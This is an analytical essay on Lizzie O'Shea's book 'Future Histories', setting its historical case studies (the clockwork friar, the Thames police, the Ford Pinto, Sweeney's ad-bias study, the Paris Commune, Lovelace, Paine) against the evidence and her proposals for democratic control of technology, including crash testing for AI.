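# Lizzie O'Shea's "Future Histories": radical history as a guide to governing digital technology

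## What is "Future Histories", and what does it mean by a "usable past"?

*Future Histories* (2019) is a book by the Australian lawyer Lizzie O'Shea about who should control digital technology. Its subtitle names Ada Lovelace, Tom Paine and the Paris Commune as sources of lessons on the subject. O'Shea draws mostly on people who never used a computer, from eighteenth-century pamphleteers to the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon. The left-wing publisher Verso released the hardback on 14 May 2019 and a paperback, with a new preface, on 17 August 2021.

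O'Shea is a principal lawyer in class actions at the firm Maurice Blackburn, where, according to Legal 500's *Elizabeth O'Shea*, she has led a case against Uber. She also chairs Digital Rights Watch, an Australian group that campaigns for human rights online. She sat on its founding board and later succeeded its first chair, Tim Singleton Norton (Digital Rights Watch, 2020), though profiles often call her the group's founder.

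O'Shea wrote "Future Histories" for people who know technology but little about radical and democratic politics, and for people who know the politics but distrust digital technology or have little experience of it. She wants to give them a common language, which she thinks depends on an agreed understanding of the past.

Her goal is democratic control of technology, meaning structures that give people more say over how digital technology is produced and developed. She contrasts this with technology capitalism, her name for an economy in which profit-seeking companies decide what digital technology is built and how. Two years before the book, *Reclaiming the future from the digital colonialists* (O'Shea, 2017) described how technology companies had combined the quest for profit with a passion for improving the world, which made them one of the few parts of the American economy that felt hopeful.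 A critic of such companies therefore has to offer another source of hope, and O'Shea offers history.

### Brooks's essay of 1918

The phrase "usable past" comes from literary criticism. The young critic Van Wyck Brooks published "On Creating a Usable Past" in the magazine *The Dial* on 11 April 1918. He complained that American writers had no tradition to build on, so each started from nothing and worked alone.

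Brooks blamed the professors. In *Usable pasts*, Brandom (2024) reads the essay closely and explains that Brooks thought anyone who succeeded in an American university had already come to terms with the commercial mind. The literary histories these professors wrote honoured authors who had passed a commercial and moral censorship, and treated American writing since about 1890 as a failure. America therefore had a literary past, but Brooks called it "a past without living value" and pictured the American writer floating in a void.

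Brooks proposed choosing a different past. Thomas Carlyle in Britain and Jules Michelet in France had written histories that living writers could use, and he saw no reason Americans couldn't do the same. He noticed that the Italians and the British understood French history differently because they needed different things from it, and that English readers wondered why Americans had neglected Herman Melville. He concluded that the spiritual past has no objective reality and "yields only what we are able to look for in it," as quoted in RealClearBooks' *The Use and Abuse of History* (2022).

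He argued that Americans should therefore begin by asking what was important to them. He was less interested in masterpieces than in tendencies, and most interested in careers that had gone wrong, such as those of Ambrose Bierce and Stephen Crane. Writers could learn from these failures that others had wanted the same things and run into the same obstacles. Writers who knew this might give up some of their "hectic individualism" and unite against their common enemies.

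Brooks spent years on the task, reading 825 books, by O'Shea's count, for *The Flowering of New England* (1936). The New Republic's review, *The Flowering of New England, 1815-1865*, credited him with recovering a "usable past" for American readers. By then the idea had spread well beyond literature. In *A usable past*, the historian H. W. Brands describes how Brooks's generation of progressives, the New Dealers of the 1930s and the New Left of the 1960s each searched American history for a national leaning towards democracy and equality, while conservatives assembled a rival past. Brands thinks that searching for a usable past draws new people to history but can also corrupt what they find there.

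O'Shea adapts Brooks's argument for a different group of people. Brooks hoped to give the creative minds of one nation a national culture, while O'Shea hopes to give technologists, activists, makers and critical thinkers a way of pursuing "digital democracy" together. Brandom calls Brooks's project basically elite, and contrasts it with the essay printed directly after it in *The Dial*, by the labour organiser Helen Marot. Marot wanted industrial schools to give workers the ability to take part in running industry. O'Shea took the phrase "usable past" from Brooks, but her aim is closer to Marot's.

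### The argument of the first chapter

For O'Shea, a usable past is history selected and told so that people can draw on it to shape the future. She admits that she is selective, borrowing Brooks's image of cutting the cloth of history to suit an agenda. In the first chapter, she moves from her complaint to her programme in four steps.

1. Public talk about technology ignores history. People discuss digital technology as if it had sprung from nothing and were a force of nature. O'Shea's mild example is Mark Zuckerberg's early assurance that a system which gives everyone a voice usually ends up somewhere good. What dismays her more is the retelling of revolutionary moments as cultural shifts, set off by a few disruptive "thought leaders".

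2. People who ignore history still have a past, but they have it by default. It contains what happened and omits what might have happened, so present arrangements look inevitable. Few people ask whether life should revolve around screens, and most accept that governments and corporations will settle how technology develops.

3. Other outcomes were possible. The present is only one of the futures that earlier people tried to claim, and O'Shea puts its arrival down to a messy struggle between interests, with no law of progress behind it. Movements that lost belong in this history alongside those that won.

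4. Recovering those struggles helps people to organise. They discover, as Brooks hoped his writers would, that others wanted what they want and met similar obstacles. O'Shea expects this to give them a common purpose and some ideas for bringing technology under democratic control.

The idea of a usable past works well against claims of inevitability, because one real alternative is enough to undermine the claim that things had to turn out as they did. It is a weaker argument for democratic control in particular, since the existence of an alternative does not show that it would have succeeded or that it was better. A movement's defeat might even count against it. O'Shea makes the fairly modest claim that democratic control offers the best chance of overcoming "some of the problems we face today". Whether it does depends on the individual comparisons in the later chapters.

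Work by the media scholar Lori Emerson illustrates the second and third steps. Emerson (2021), in *Six (Difficult and Inconvenient) Values to Reclaim the Future with Old Media*, borrows O'Shea's term "future histories" for overlooked histories that could lead to alternative futures. One of her examples is an Altair 8800b, a 1976 computer that still usually works in her Colorado laboratory. Its owners could open, alter and repair it. The Altair gives people who have only used sealed laptops that last three to five years a reason to suspect that computers could have developed differently.

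### The mechanical friar

O'Shea opens her book with a sixteenth-century machine, a clockwork friar. In April 1562 Don Carlos, the seventeen-year-old heir to the Spanish throne, fell down a flight of stairs at Alcalá de Henares and struck his head. His doctors could not help him and expected him to die. Local people brought the century-old corpse of a Franciscan friar, Diego de Alcalá, to his bedside. The prince touched it, drew his hands across his face, and recovered within a month. He later said that a figure in a Franciscan habit had visited him and promised he would live. The Church made Diego a saint in 1588. According to the legend, the prince's father, Philip II, had his engineer Juanelo Turriano build the clockwork friar in thanks.

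The Smithsonian in Washington owns the friar. O'Shea's account relies on the sculptor Elizabeth King's essay *Clockwork Prayer*. King describes a figure of wood and iron, 15 inches high, with a spring that its operator winds with a key. The friar walks in a square, beats his chest with one arm, raises and lowers a cross and rosary with the other, rolls his eyes and mouths silent prayers. Now and then he kisses the cross. The maker stored these movements in cams, which are discs or barrels with specially shaped edges. As a cam turns, a lever resting on its edge rises and falls, moving a limb or an eye. A single spike on the disc that works the mouth produces the kiss. A second, hidden lever held the wound mechanism still, so the operator could wind it out of sight and then put the friar on a table, where he appeared to set off by himself.

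For O'Shea, this object shows that technology is a craft. Its maker had to be both engineer and artist, and finished the inner parts beautifully although nobody else was meant to see them. The object also shows how concealment produces awe. Spectators who could not see the gears saw something close to magic, and O'Shea thinks the "magic" of modern technology has a similar effect, making its course seem beyond argument and the people in charge of it seem like great figures of history. This is a small example of the default past in her second step.

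The friar also shows who gains from such awe. King and David Todd, the Smithsonian's conservator, agreed that the operator's status would leap once people saw the little figure move. Todd, only half joking, compared possessing it to owning the Pentium chip a couple of years earlier. O'Shea applies this idea to the powerful people now at the leading edge of technology. She imagines that a comparable object today would come from a Chinese factory with appalling conditions and be designed to wear out, with an attractive surface that conceals the labour that went into it. She attributes the difference to scale and commodification. That seems right as far as it goes, but a treasure made for a court presents the sixteenth century too favourably, and an ordinary workshop of the time would be a fairer match for the factory.

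O'Shea draws the political lesson that skill like Turriano's could be used to solve humanity's problems "only if we take the power out of the hands of kings."

King calls the story "only an hypothesis" and Turriano's authorship a conjecture. She found no mention of the friar in the historical sources, and the royal inventories apparently do not list him either. He surfaced in the antiquities trade in the 1970s. The account of the royal commission seems to go back to a letter of November 1975 by Father Servus Gieben, a Capuchin historian in Rome, who had worked from photographs that a dealer sent him. Museums have not settled since then whether the story is true. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *The Moving Monk*, a loan record, gives a date of about 1550, some twelve years before the prince fell, and only attributes the figure to Turriano. Butler (2024), in *The Androids of the 16th Century*,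 an article for the Getty on a later book by King and Todd, still gives the origin as "Spain or South Germany".

O'Shea is also cautious at first, writing that no one really knows where the friar came from. By the end of the story, she states as fact that Turriano created it and that it commemorated the prince's recovery. Her points about craft and concealment hold regardless of who made it, but her line about kings is less secure because it depends on a royal commission for which there is very little evidence.

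A doctor at the time insisted that the cure "was of natural origins", and O'Shea treats his remark as a message to later generations to seek evidence and to remember that people can understand causes and sometimes influence them. He was brave to say it, since King notes that a physician who disputed the prince's testimony risked a charge of heresy. He was also right to look for a natural cause, but he credited medicine, and King judges that the bleeding, purging and probing with unsterile instruments probably did more harm than good.

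### What the book is not

Early in the book, O'Shea says she is trying to read technology, history and theory together, rather than write about any one of them alone. She wants to suggest ideas, identify points of conflict and start a conversation about which histories matter for designing the future. She does not offer a complete account of what is wrong with digital society, exhaustive histories of the events she uses, or prescriptive solutions.

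It would be unreasonable, then, to fault her for leaving out most of the history of the Paris Commune. It is fair to ask whether the parts she uses are accurate and whether they fit the modern problem she sets beside them, since she wants readers to act on the comparison. And her chapter titles are a good deal bolder than her disclaimers. Every one of them is a claim or a command, with the historical or other material usually left to the subtitle. (The "American Novelist" of the first subtitle is Brooks, who was a critic and literary historian.)

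| Chapter | Title | Subtitle, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We Need a Usable Past for a Democratic Future | The automaton of a Spanish prince, and the living history of an American novelist |
| 2 | An Internet Built around Consumption Is a Bad Place to Live | How Sigmund Freud and Jane Jacobs imagined cities |
| 3 | Digital Surveillance Cannot Make Us Safe | How the London docks policed workers' bodies and time |
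| 4 | Technology Is as Biased as Its Makers | Cars that explode, algorithms that are racist, and design that serves profit |
| 5 | Technological Utopianism Is Dangerous | Why the Paris Commune outdoes the technology billionaires |
| 6 | Collaborative Work Is Liberating and Effective | From Lovelace to Linux, by way of "poetical philosophy" |
| 7 | Digital Citizenship Is a Collective Endeavor | Public participation, a revolutionary idea of Tom Paine's |
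| 8 | Automation Can Mean Less Work and More Living | Stopping work in order to build robots that eat the rich |
| 9 | We Need Digital Self-Determination, Not Just Privacy | Freedom in the theory of Frantz Fanon |
| 10 | The Digital World Is an Environment That Needs to Be Cared For | What modern infrastructure can take from ancient governance |
| 11 | Protect the Digital Commons! | A call to bring cows into social ownership |
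| Conclusion | History Is for the Future | A different world is coming |

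## What does the book say is wrong with digital technology?

O'Shea's criticism starts with the internet's business model, surveillance capitalism. The term, which the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff made famous, means making money by collecting data on people's behaviour and using it to predict and influence them. In an adaptation of chapter 4 for the website Longreads, O'Shea (2019) explains that whenever someone clicks on a website, companies compete in an instant auction to show that person an advertisement, basing their bids on what they know of the person's habits. She calls the profile behind these bids an "abstract identity", a history of the self "defined by and for consumption".

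Chapter 2 compares this internet to cities described by two earlier writers. In *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), Sigmund Freud compared a mind that keeps its whole past to a Rome in which every building ever put up is still standing. Jane Jacobs argued in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961) that neighbourhoods thrive on a mixture of uses and decline when planners give them a single purpose. A profile that keeps every click might resemble Freud's Rome, except that a company owns it, and an internet designed mainly for selling might resemble the single-purpose districts that Jacobs disliked. O'Shea concludes in the chapter's title that such an internet is "a bad place to live". Jacobs thought shopkeepers helped to keep a street safe, so her ideas count against an internet where commerce crowds out everything else, not against commerce itself.

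### Policing the London docks

Governments also want the data that companies collect. O'Shea quotes James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, who told the Senate in 2016 that intelligence services might use networked household devices for surveillance, location tracking and recruitment. In chapter 3 she argues that digital surveillance cannot make people safe, drawing on the history of a police force founded on the River Thames in 1798.

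*Protecting democracy in an increasingly digital world* (O'Shea, 2026) describes how merchants in the port of London were losing stock to the dockers who handled it. The dockers thought they had a right to top up their wages in this way, but the merchants thought it was theft. The merchants pooled their money to pay for a scheme by the magistrate John Harriott, the statistician Patrick Colquhoun and the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The resulting Marine Police Office watched the dockers and held them to the terms of waged labour. Dockers who went on taking goods now risked arrest.

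Colquhoun thought that walls, locks and bars did little to prevent crime, and that men held back when they feared immediate detection and certain punishment. Watching people, with an occasional show of force, was therefore a cheap way to keep order. The merchants' losses fell sharply at little cost to them, and the founders then persuaded Parliament to support the office. The state took over the office two years after it opened, which gave the merchants a police force at public expense.

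O'Shea infers that the police understood safety as preserving a social order, and that they still do. She argues that if the public lets police and intelligence agencies define safety, those agencies will use each new technology in increasingly oppressive ways.

She calls the office the first modern police force, which is debatable. Paris had had a lieutenant of police since 1667, and the Bow Street magistrates in London had employed paid officers since about 1749. Her argument doesn't depend on the claim, because it rests on who paid for the office and whom it watched. Colquhoun's reports of success also call for some caution, because he was asking Parliament for money. But if they are roughly right, surveillance on the Thames did make the merchants' cargo safer. The example is a better reason to ask "safe for whom?" than to accept the chapter's title, "Digital Surveillance Cannot Make Us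 Safe". The method also differs, because Colquhoun's dockers had to know they were being watched to feel dread, while companies that collect data for advertising usually do better if nobody notices.

### From bad drivers to bad cars

Chapter 4 is about algorithmic bias, which occurs when an automated system treats some groups systematically worse than others, whether or not anyone intended it. O'Shea approaches the subject through the story of the Ford Pinto. On 28 May 1972, Lily Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a Californian freeway, with her thirteen-year-old neighbour Richard Grimshaw beside her, when the engine stalled. Another car hit the Pinto from behind at around 30 miles an hour, and the Pinto burst into flames. Gray died of her burns, and Grimshaw survived with permanent injuries to his face and body.

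A decade earlier, most people would have blamed a driver. O'Shea quotes John Gordon, the president of General Motors, who told a safety congress in 1961 that designing cars to make collisions harmless was a mixture of "defeatism and wishful thinking", and that the answer was to teach drivers. The audience applauded. The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked this view in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). One of his targets was General Motors' Corvair, whose steering problems led to more than a hundred lawsuits. Nader traced the tragedy to the engineers who designed the car. He also calculated that the country spent about $166 on safety research per road death, only a quarter of it from the industry, compared with $53,000 per aviation death.

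Once people saw car crashes as partly the result of design, they could ask designers to prevent them and governments to make sure designers did. O'Shea wants people to think about software in the same way. She does not blame "evil engineers", because the people who designed the Ford Pinto worked for executives who ignored safety and competed with companies that ignored it too.

### What Ford's memo was for

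The journalist Mark Dowie made the Pinto notorious with Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977). He wrote that Ford had waited eight years to make cheap improvements because a cost-benefit analysis, with a price on human life, showed that making them sooner would not pay. The table that Mother Jones (1977) printed from an internal Ford memorandum contains this arithmetic:

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
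|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Changes to cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | $11 | about $137 million |

Following Dowie, O'Shea writes that Ford weighed the prices of deaths and injuries against the cost of making the Pinto safer. She calls the method "callous and impossible to justify".

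The memo's heading refers to fuel leakage in a static rollover test, but the Pinto's weakness was in rear-end collisions. The memo also covers 12.5 million vehicles, including light trucks, while Dowie himself put the number of Pintos on the road at a little over two million. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined the evidence in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). According to a summary on the legal blog Overlawyered, he found that the memo dealt with American cars in general and did not consider legal liability, so Ford was not weighing a design change against the price of settling with victims. Ford had prepared the memo for the federal safety regulator, and Schwartz traced the $200,000 value for a life to the regulator's own figures.

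Schwartz also doubted that the Pinto was unusually deadly. O'Shea reports estimates of hundreds to thousands of people killed or injured, and later writes of hundreds, possibly thousands, "being burned alive". Schwartz cites the regulator's investigation, which found 27 deaths. The philosopher John Danley goes through Schwartz's other figures in *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005). For every million Pintos in use there were 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year, against 7.3 for small cars and 6.8 for all vehicles. The Pinto's death rate in all accidents was 8.7 per cent below the average for subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7 per cent below it in 1976.

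These comparisons only partly address the complaint, which was about fires after rear-end collisions. On that narrower measure, a Ford analysis for 1975 to 1980 gave the Pinto a rate of 2.74, against 2.24 for comparable cars. Schwartz warned against reading much into this gap of about a fifth, because the comparison group included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back, and the Pinto's figure included later cars that Ford had already modified. The Pinto was therefore an ordinary small car overall, but probably somewhat worse than its rivals in the kind of crash that killed Lily Gray.

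The stronger evidence against Ford came out in Grimshaw's lawsuit. Justice Tamura's appeal judgment in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) described how Ford's crash tests at 21 miles an hour had driven the tank forward and punctured it. The car's styling had put the tank behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a blow. A stiffer rear, a smoother axle, a better bumper and more room would together have cost $15.30 per car. They would have kept the tank safe if a car the size of the one that hit Gray's had struck it at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Her Pinto was hit at somewhere between 28 and 37. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash tests, testified that the company's top managers knew of the danger and went ahead to save money. A company report of April 1971 set out what Ford would save by putting off even minimal fixes.

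An appeal court views the evidence in the light most favourable to the winning side, so this is the plaintiffs' version. The jury believed it and awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. A jury in Indiana later acquitted Ford of criminal charges over the deaths of three teenage girls in another Pinto.

O'Shea's lesson still holds, but she cites the wrong document for it. Ford knew from its tests that the tank was weak, knew of cheap remedies, and sold the car without them. The sociologists Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, go further and argue that nobody at Ford ever took a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle. They see the car as the routine product of separate departments, working in an industry and legal setting that treated such risks as normal. Their account contradicts Copp, but it supports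 O'Shea's view better than a memo proving one person's guilt would, because she says that scandals of this kind come from the conditions companies work in and will recur until those conditions change.

### The "arrest" advertisements

O'Shea's digital counterpart to the Pinto is an advertisement. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor with no criminal record, typed her own name into Google while looking for an old paper and saw an advertisement headlined "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" When a white colleague, Adam Tanner, ran a similar search, the same company's advertisement appeared without that headline.

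To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier studies of names given mostly to black or mostly to white babies. She then searched the web for real people with those names and collected 2,184 full names. Where she could find a photograph, it matched the expected race for 88 per cent of the black-identifying names and 96 per cent of the white-identifying ones. In September and October 2012 she searched for each full name once on Google and once on the website of the news agency Reuters, which carried advertisements supplied by Google, and recorded the advertisements that appeared.

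Several companies were selling public records, but only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest" in its advertisements. On Reuters, 60 per cent of its advertisements for black-identifying names suggested an arrest (291 of 488), compared with 48 per cent for white-identifying names (308 of 638). On Google, the shares were 92 per cent (335 of 366) and 80 per cent (53 of 66). Both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. Dustin, a mostly white name, was among the exceptions and drew "arrest" wording 81 per cent of the time on Reuters.

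Sweeney also applied a test that American regulators use to detect discrimination in hiring, which compares how often each group gets the better outcome. On Reuters, 40 per cent of the advertisements for black-identifying names were neutral, compared with 52 per cent for white-identifying names. The first rate is 77 per cent of the second. In employment, a ratio below 80 per cent can mean the employer is held responsible for discrimination, even if it was unintended.

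Google's system for choosing between advertisements could produce such a gap with no racist instruction in it:

1. An advertiser supplies several wordings for the same search, because it does not know which will attract most clicks.
2. Google at first gives every wording an equal chance of appearing.
3. When people click on one wording more than the others, the system raises its chances.
4. Later searchers therefore see that wording more often, including people who would never have clicked on it.

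If people looking up a Latanya click on an "Arrested?" ad slightly more often than people looking up a Jill, the system will reproduce their suspicion by showing the ad more often to everyone else who looks up a Latanya. This also makes money, since the advertiser pays for each click.

O'Shea states as fact that the machine "learns to associate African American names with criminality". Sweeney presents this as one possibility and says that finding the cause is beyond the scope of her paper. Instant Checkmate might have supplied the "arrest" wordings more often for black names, although its founders told her that they had assigned the texts by last name. The way Google stores advertisements for quick delivery might also have contributed. O'Shea also treats a suspicion as a finding when she quotes the study's "clear outcome". The sentence comes from the start of the paper, where Sweeney describes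 the pattern she suspected from a few handpicked examples. Her eventual findings were narrower, and white names often drew the word "arrest" too.

The comparison with Ford is weaker here because Ford had crash tests that showed what its car would do. O'Shea says that Google's decision makers calculate that fixing such problems would cost them more than ignoring them, but she produces no equivalent of those tests, and Sweeney's study does not show that anyone at Google knew of the pattern before she found it. O'Shea argues more convincingly that Google was "best placed" to know, since it had designed the system and had the advertisers' texts and the record of clicks, while an outsider could discover the problem only by accident. This supports making companies look for bias, but it does not show that Google found some and kept quiet.

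### The makers and their secrets

The chapter's title, "Technology Is as Biased as Its Makers", doesn't quite fit the advertisements, because by O'Shea's own account the prejudice came from the people who clicked on them. Her actual claim is that a different group of makers would have foreseen the problem. She cites a finding that ten large Silicon Valley companies did not employ a single black woman in 2016. She thinks the same lack of diversity explains why companies sell networked household devices with so little thought for domestic violence. In a 2014 survey of organisations that help victims, 97 per cent said abusers were using technology to harass, monitor or threaten their clients. O'Shea accepts that technology companies cannot be expected to cure domestic violence, but she wants them to consider it before they make products such as toys with microphones.

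O'Shea thinks hiring a wider range of people would not be enough. She also wants engineers to be able to refuse harmful work without risking their jobs, and she trusts collective refusals more than codes of ethics imposed from above. One of her examples is the petition that 4,000 Google workers signed against a military project.

Secrecy is the other obstacle. Nader had complained that it shielded car makers from accountability, and O'Shea finds a modern case in the New York courts. Prosecutors there relied on software that interprets tiny, mixed samples of DNA. Defence lawyers asked for the code but did not get it, so they reverse-engineered the program with help from science interns and forensic experts, and a judge then ruled the evidence unreliable. O'Shea proposes that courts treat a program like an expert witness, whose assumptions the other side may question. She considers the objection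 that criminals could learn to evade a system they can inspect, but replies that the right to a lawyer and the right to silence also help some guilty people, and societies keep them because trials would be unfair otherwise. Her reply is persuasive for courts but weaker for a commercial system such as a spam filter, where nobody's liberty is at stake and evasion is the main problem.

### Crash tests for AI

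O'Shea says fairly little about artificial intelligence as a danger in itself. She notes that the possibility of a third world war dominates many discussions of it, and that many of the people leading them are rich white men. She quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who suggested that for such men the biggest threat might be "an artificially intelligent apex predator", while people who already face bias are living with the threats now. O'Shea leaves open whether the larger fear is justified ("however valid") and turns to what it reveals about the people who hold it. But their wealth and race don't affect whether they are right, and a society could reasonably worry about both kinds of harm.

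Engineers often cannot explain why a machine-learning system gave a particular answer, so O'Shea wants these systems tested thoroughly before release. "Why shouldn't we have crash testing for artificial intelligence?" she asks. She also proposes a certification process, trials with a broader range of users, and a proper appeal for anyone subject to an automated decision. A panel of experts independent of the industry would advise on testing and investigate failures. She thinks self-regulation is insufficient and wants democratically accountable authorities to set the standards.

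O'Shea herself reports a warning about this from the history of the Pinto. When the federal regulator tested the car after Dowie's article, it changed the usual procedure. It raised the speed, rammed the Pinto with a different car, weighted to make the most contact with the fuel tank, and left the headlights on as a possible source of ignition. The regulator said these changes made the test closer to a real accident. O'Shea concedes that their "clear effect" was to make the Pinto fail, and that Ford could not have known it would have to meet such a standard. The campaigners who had petitioned for the investigation stress the results instead. According to the Center for Auto Safety, one 1976 Pinto lost all the fuel in its tank in less than a minute after an impact at about 30 miles an hour.

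O'Shea concludes that standards should rise as people learn more about an industry. The regulator did later raise them in the ordinary way. According to *Polishing up the Pinto*, it announced in 2000 that it would raise the speed in its fuel-system crash test from 30 to 50 miles an hour. A rule that applies to every manufacturer and gives them notice is a much better model for AI than a special test for one product in the middle of a scandal. Bias is also harder to test for than a leak. Anyone can see petrol on the ground, but a tester of hiring software must first decide which groups to compare and how large a difference to allow.

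Governments have taken up parts of the proposal since 2019. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has tested leading companies' new models before release, with the companies' agreement. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements that systems for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring must meet before they go on sale, though most of their developers can do the checking themselves. New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to what O'Shea had in mind. Since July 2023 the city has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how the tool treats each sex and racial group, using much the same ratio that Sweeney calculated, and the employer must publish a summary. But the law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

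## What does the book propose, and which movements does it learn from?

New York's employers must publish their audits, but applicants the software rejects get no say in what happens next. Chapters 5 to 11 of "Future Histories" are about how people might get that say. Some of these chapters contain quite specific proposals, though reviewers have complained that O'Shea's proposals are thin.

### The Paris Commune and Facebook's rules

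Chapter 5 attacks technological utopianism, the belief that technology, led by inventors and entrepreneurs, will by itself produce a good society. Its main example is Elon Musk, whose visions of the future are "mired in a musty Victorian-era utopianism", according to Verso's description of the book. Utopias of that era tended to leave out politics. In Edward Bellamy's American bestseller *Looking Backward* (1888), a man falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find that industry has merged peacefully into one national business and ended poverty. Unlike Musk's companies, which belong to him and his fellow investors, Bellamy's business belonged to the nation.

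O'Shea prefers the Paris Commune, the elected revolutionary government that ran Paris for 72 days in 1871 before the French army crushed it. About 230,000 men voted for its council while the national government, which had fled to Versailles, prepared to retake the city. The council capped officials' pay, banned night work in bakeries and decreed that workers' co-operatives should take over workshops whose owners had left. A summary on the podcast site New Books Network presents the Commune as an early experiment in sharing resources, as people do on the internet.

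O'Shea explained the purpose of the comparison in *The Judgement of Paris*, a 2021 essay for *The Baffler*. She takes from Kristin Ross, a scholar of the Paris Commune, the idea that personal autonomy and social solidarity strengthen each other. Facebook's users get little practice in either, because the company sets "community standards" centrally and enforces them with automated takedowns. O'Shea considers what people may say in public a political question, and she writes that people who demand that technology companies clean up their sites are "appointing them as cops".

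A painting by Gustave Courbet, who sat on the Commune's council, later led to a dispute of this kind. Facebook closed the account of a French schoolteacher, Frédéric Durand-Baïssas, after he posted a photograph of Courbet's *L'Origine du monde*, a close-up of a woman's genitals. A Paris court ruled that Facebook had broken its contract by doing so without notice. Higgins explains that the court awarded him no damages partly because he had been able to open a new account. After years of litigation, the two sides settled in August 2019 and the money went to a Paris street art association (Harris, 2019, *Long-running Facebook battle over censored Courbet painting gets happy ending*), but the teacher still had no part in writing Facebook's rules.

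O'Shea suggests that Facebook should have to reveal how its newsfeed algorithm works and let users redesign their own feeds. She would ban microtargeting, the use of people's data to aim advertisements at narrow audiences. Groups of a certain size would have paid moderators, elected and accountable like district councillors. A board of elected representatives would apply a public charter to disputes over content. She offers these proposals tentatively, as a few ideas among many that people might try or discard.

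The Paris Commune governed one city for 72 days, so it offers limited evidence about governing a network with more than three billion users. The Communards showed that people with little experience of office could take over a large city's services at short notice. It is unclear whether they could have kept going, and turnout had already dropped sharply at by-elections in April. Popular control did not make them tolerant either. They closed newspapers that sided with Versailles, which is an awkward precedent for reforming content moderation, although a city under bombardment is hardly a fair test of how tolerant popular control can be.

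Facebook's own experiment with voting is closer to the modern case. From 2009 the company let users vote on changes to its policies and promised to obey the result if 30 per cent of active users took part. In December 2012 about 668,000 people voted on a set of changes that would end the voting, and 88 per cent opposed them. Turnout was less than a tenth of one per cent of Facebook's billion users, far short of the some 300 million votes required within a week, so the company went ahead. With such a high threshold, the episode reveals little about what users would do with real power, but it does suggest that a ballot of everyone is a poor way to write rules for a network of that size. Lydia Khalil of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recommends handing such decisions to small, representative groups that study the issue in depth first.

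The Communards also had an answer to the problem of scale. Their declaration of 19 April 1871 called for self-governing communes all over France, joined in a voluntary federation. The social network Mastodon works in a similar way. Each server has its own rules, and its administrators choose which other servers to connect with. Under such an arrangement, Durand-Baïssas would not have to depend on a worldwide vote about French nudes.

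Small communities can still be undemocratic. The media scholar Nathan Schneider, who discussed his book *Governable Spaces* on the podcast Accidental Gods, argues that online groups usually leave founders and administrators in charge, with no way to vote them out. O'Shea's proposal for elected moderators would deal with that problem. The comparison with Paris is most convincing for groups of about this size.

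### From Lovelace to Linux

Chapter 6 argues that collaborative work is liberating and effective, and begins with Ada Lovelace and Charles Babbage. Verso's description of the book wrongly credits them with having "together designed the world's first computer". Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical calculator that would take its instructions from punched cards, and had worked on it for years before Lovelace wrote about it. It was the first design for a general-purpose computer, but he never built it, as O'Shea (2019) acknowledges in *What Ada Lovelace can teach us about digital technology*.

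In 1843 Lovelace translated an article on the engine by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea and added notes that made up about two-thirds of the published text. She saw that a machine able to manipulate symbols by rules could work with more than numbers, and suggested that it might compose music. O'Shea calls this a leap "from calculation to computation".

The partnership is odd evidence for the chapter's title, because Babbage refused Lovelace's offer to manage the practical and public side of his work. O'Shea thinks a more practical Babbage might have spared the world a century's wait. That may be true, but the British government had also stopped paying after spending about £17,000 on his previous machine without getting a finished one. The story better supports her other point, that invention depends on education, money and social attitudes as well as on individuals. For example, one of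 Lovelace's tutors warned her mother that mathematics demanded more physical strength than a woman had.

O'Shea then turns to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Drawing on the historian Kevin Binfield, she argues that they objected to machines that cut costs at workers' expense or made shoddy goods, and did not want to return to the past. She explains their anger through Karl Marx's idea of alienation. People recognise themselves in what they make, but a wage worker's product belongs to someone else, and industrial work is often reduced to a repetitive task.

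Linux, the operating system in the chapter's subtitle, is a much better example of work without that loss. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released the first version in 1991 and invited others to improve it. Its licence lets anyone use, study and change the code, but anyone who distributes a changed version must share the code on the same terms. Linux now runs most web servers and all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which justifies calling this way of working "effective". The word "liberating" needs some qualification, because companies such as Intel and Google now employ most of the people who write Linux.

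### Tom Paine's ground rent

Tom Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American and French revolutions, believed in the free flow of opinion. In *The Age of Paine*, a 1995 article for *Wired*, the journalist Jon Katz claimed that the internet was where this belief lived on. In chapter 7, O'Shea also takes up Paine's economics, asking, according to New Books Network, whether his theories of "democratic economic redistribution" can guide debates over digital access. Paine set out those theories most fully in *Agrarian Justice* (1797).

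He started from the claim that the uncultivated earth was the common property of the human race. A farmer who improves land owns the improvement but not the earth itself, and therefore owes everyone else a ground rent. Paine proposed to collect this rent when owners died, taking 10 per cent of each estate and a further 10 per cent if the heirs were not close family. The fund would pay rich and poor alike, because all of them had lost the same inheritance. He estimated the cost for England:

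| Recipients | Payment | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 people reaching the age of 21 | £15, once | £1,350,000 |
| 400,000 people aged 50 or over | £10 a year for life | £4,000,000 |
| Blind and disabled people unable to earn a living | £10 a year | from the remaining £316,666 |
| Whole fund | | £5,666,666 |

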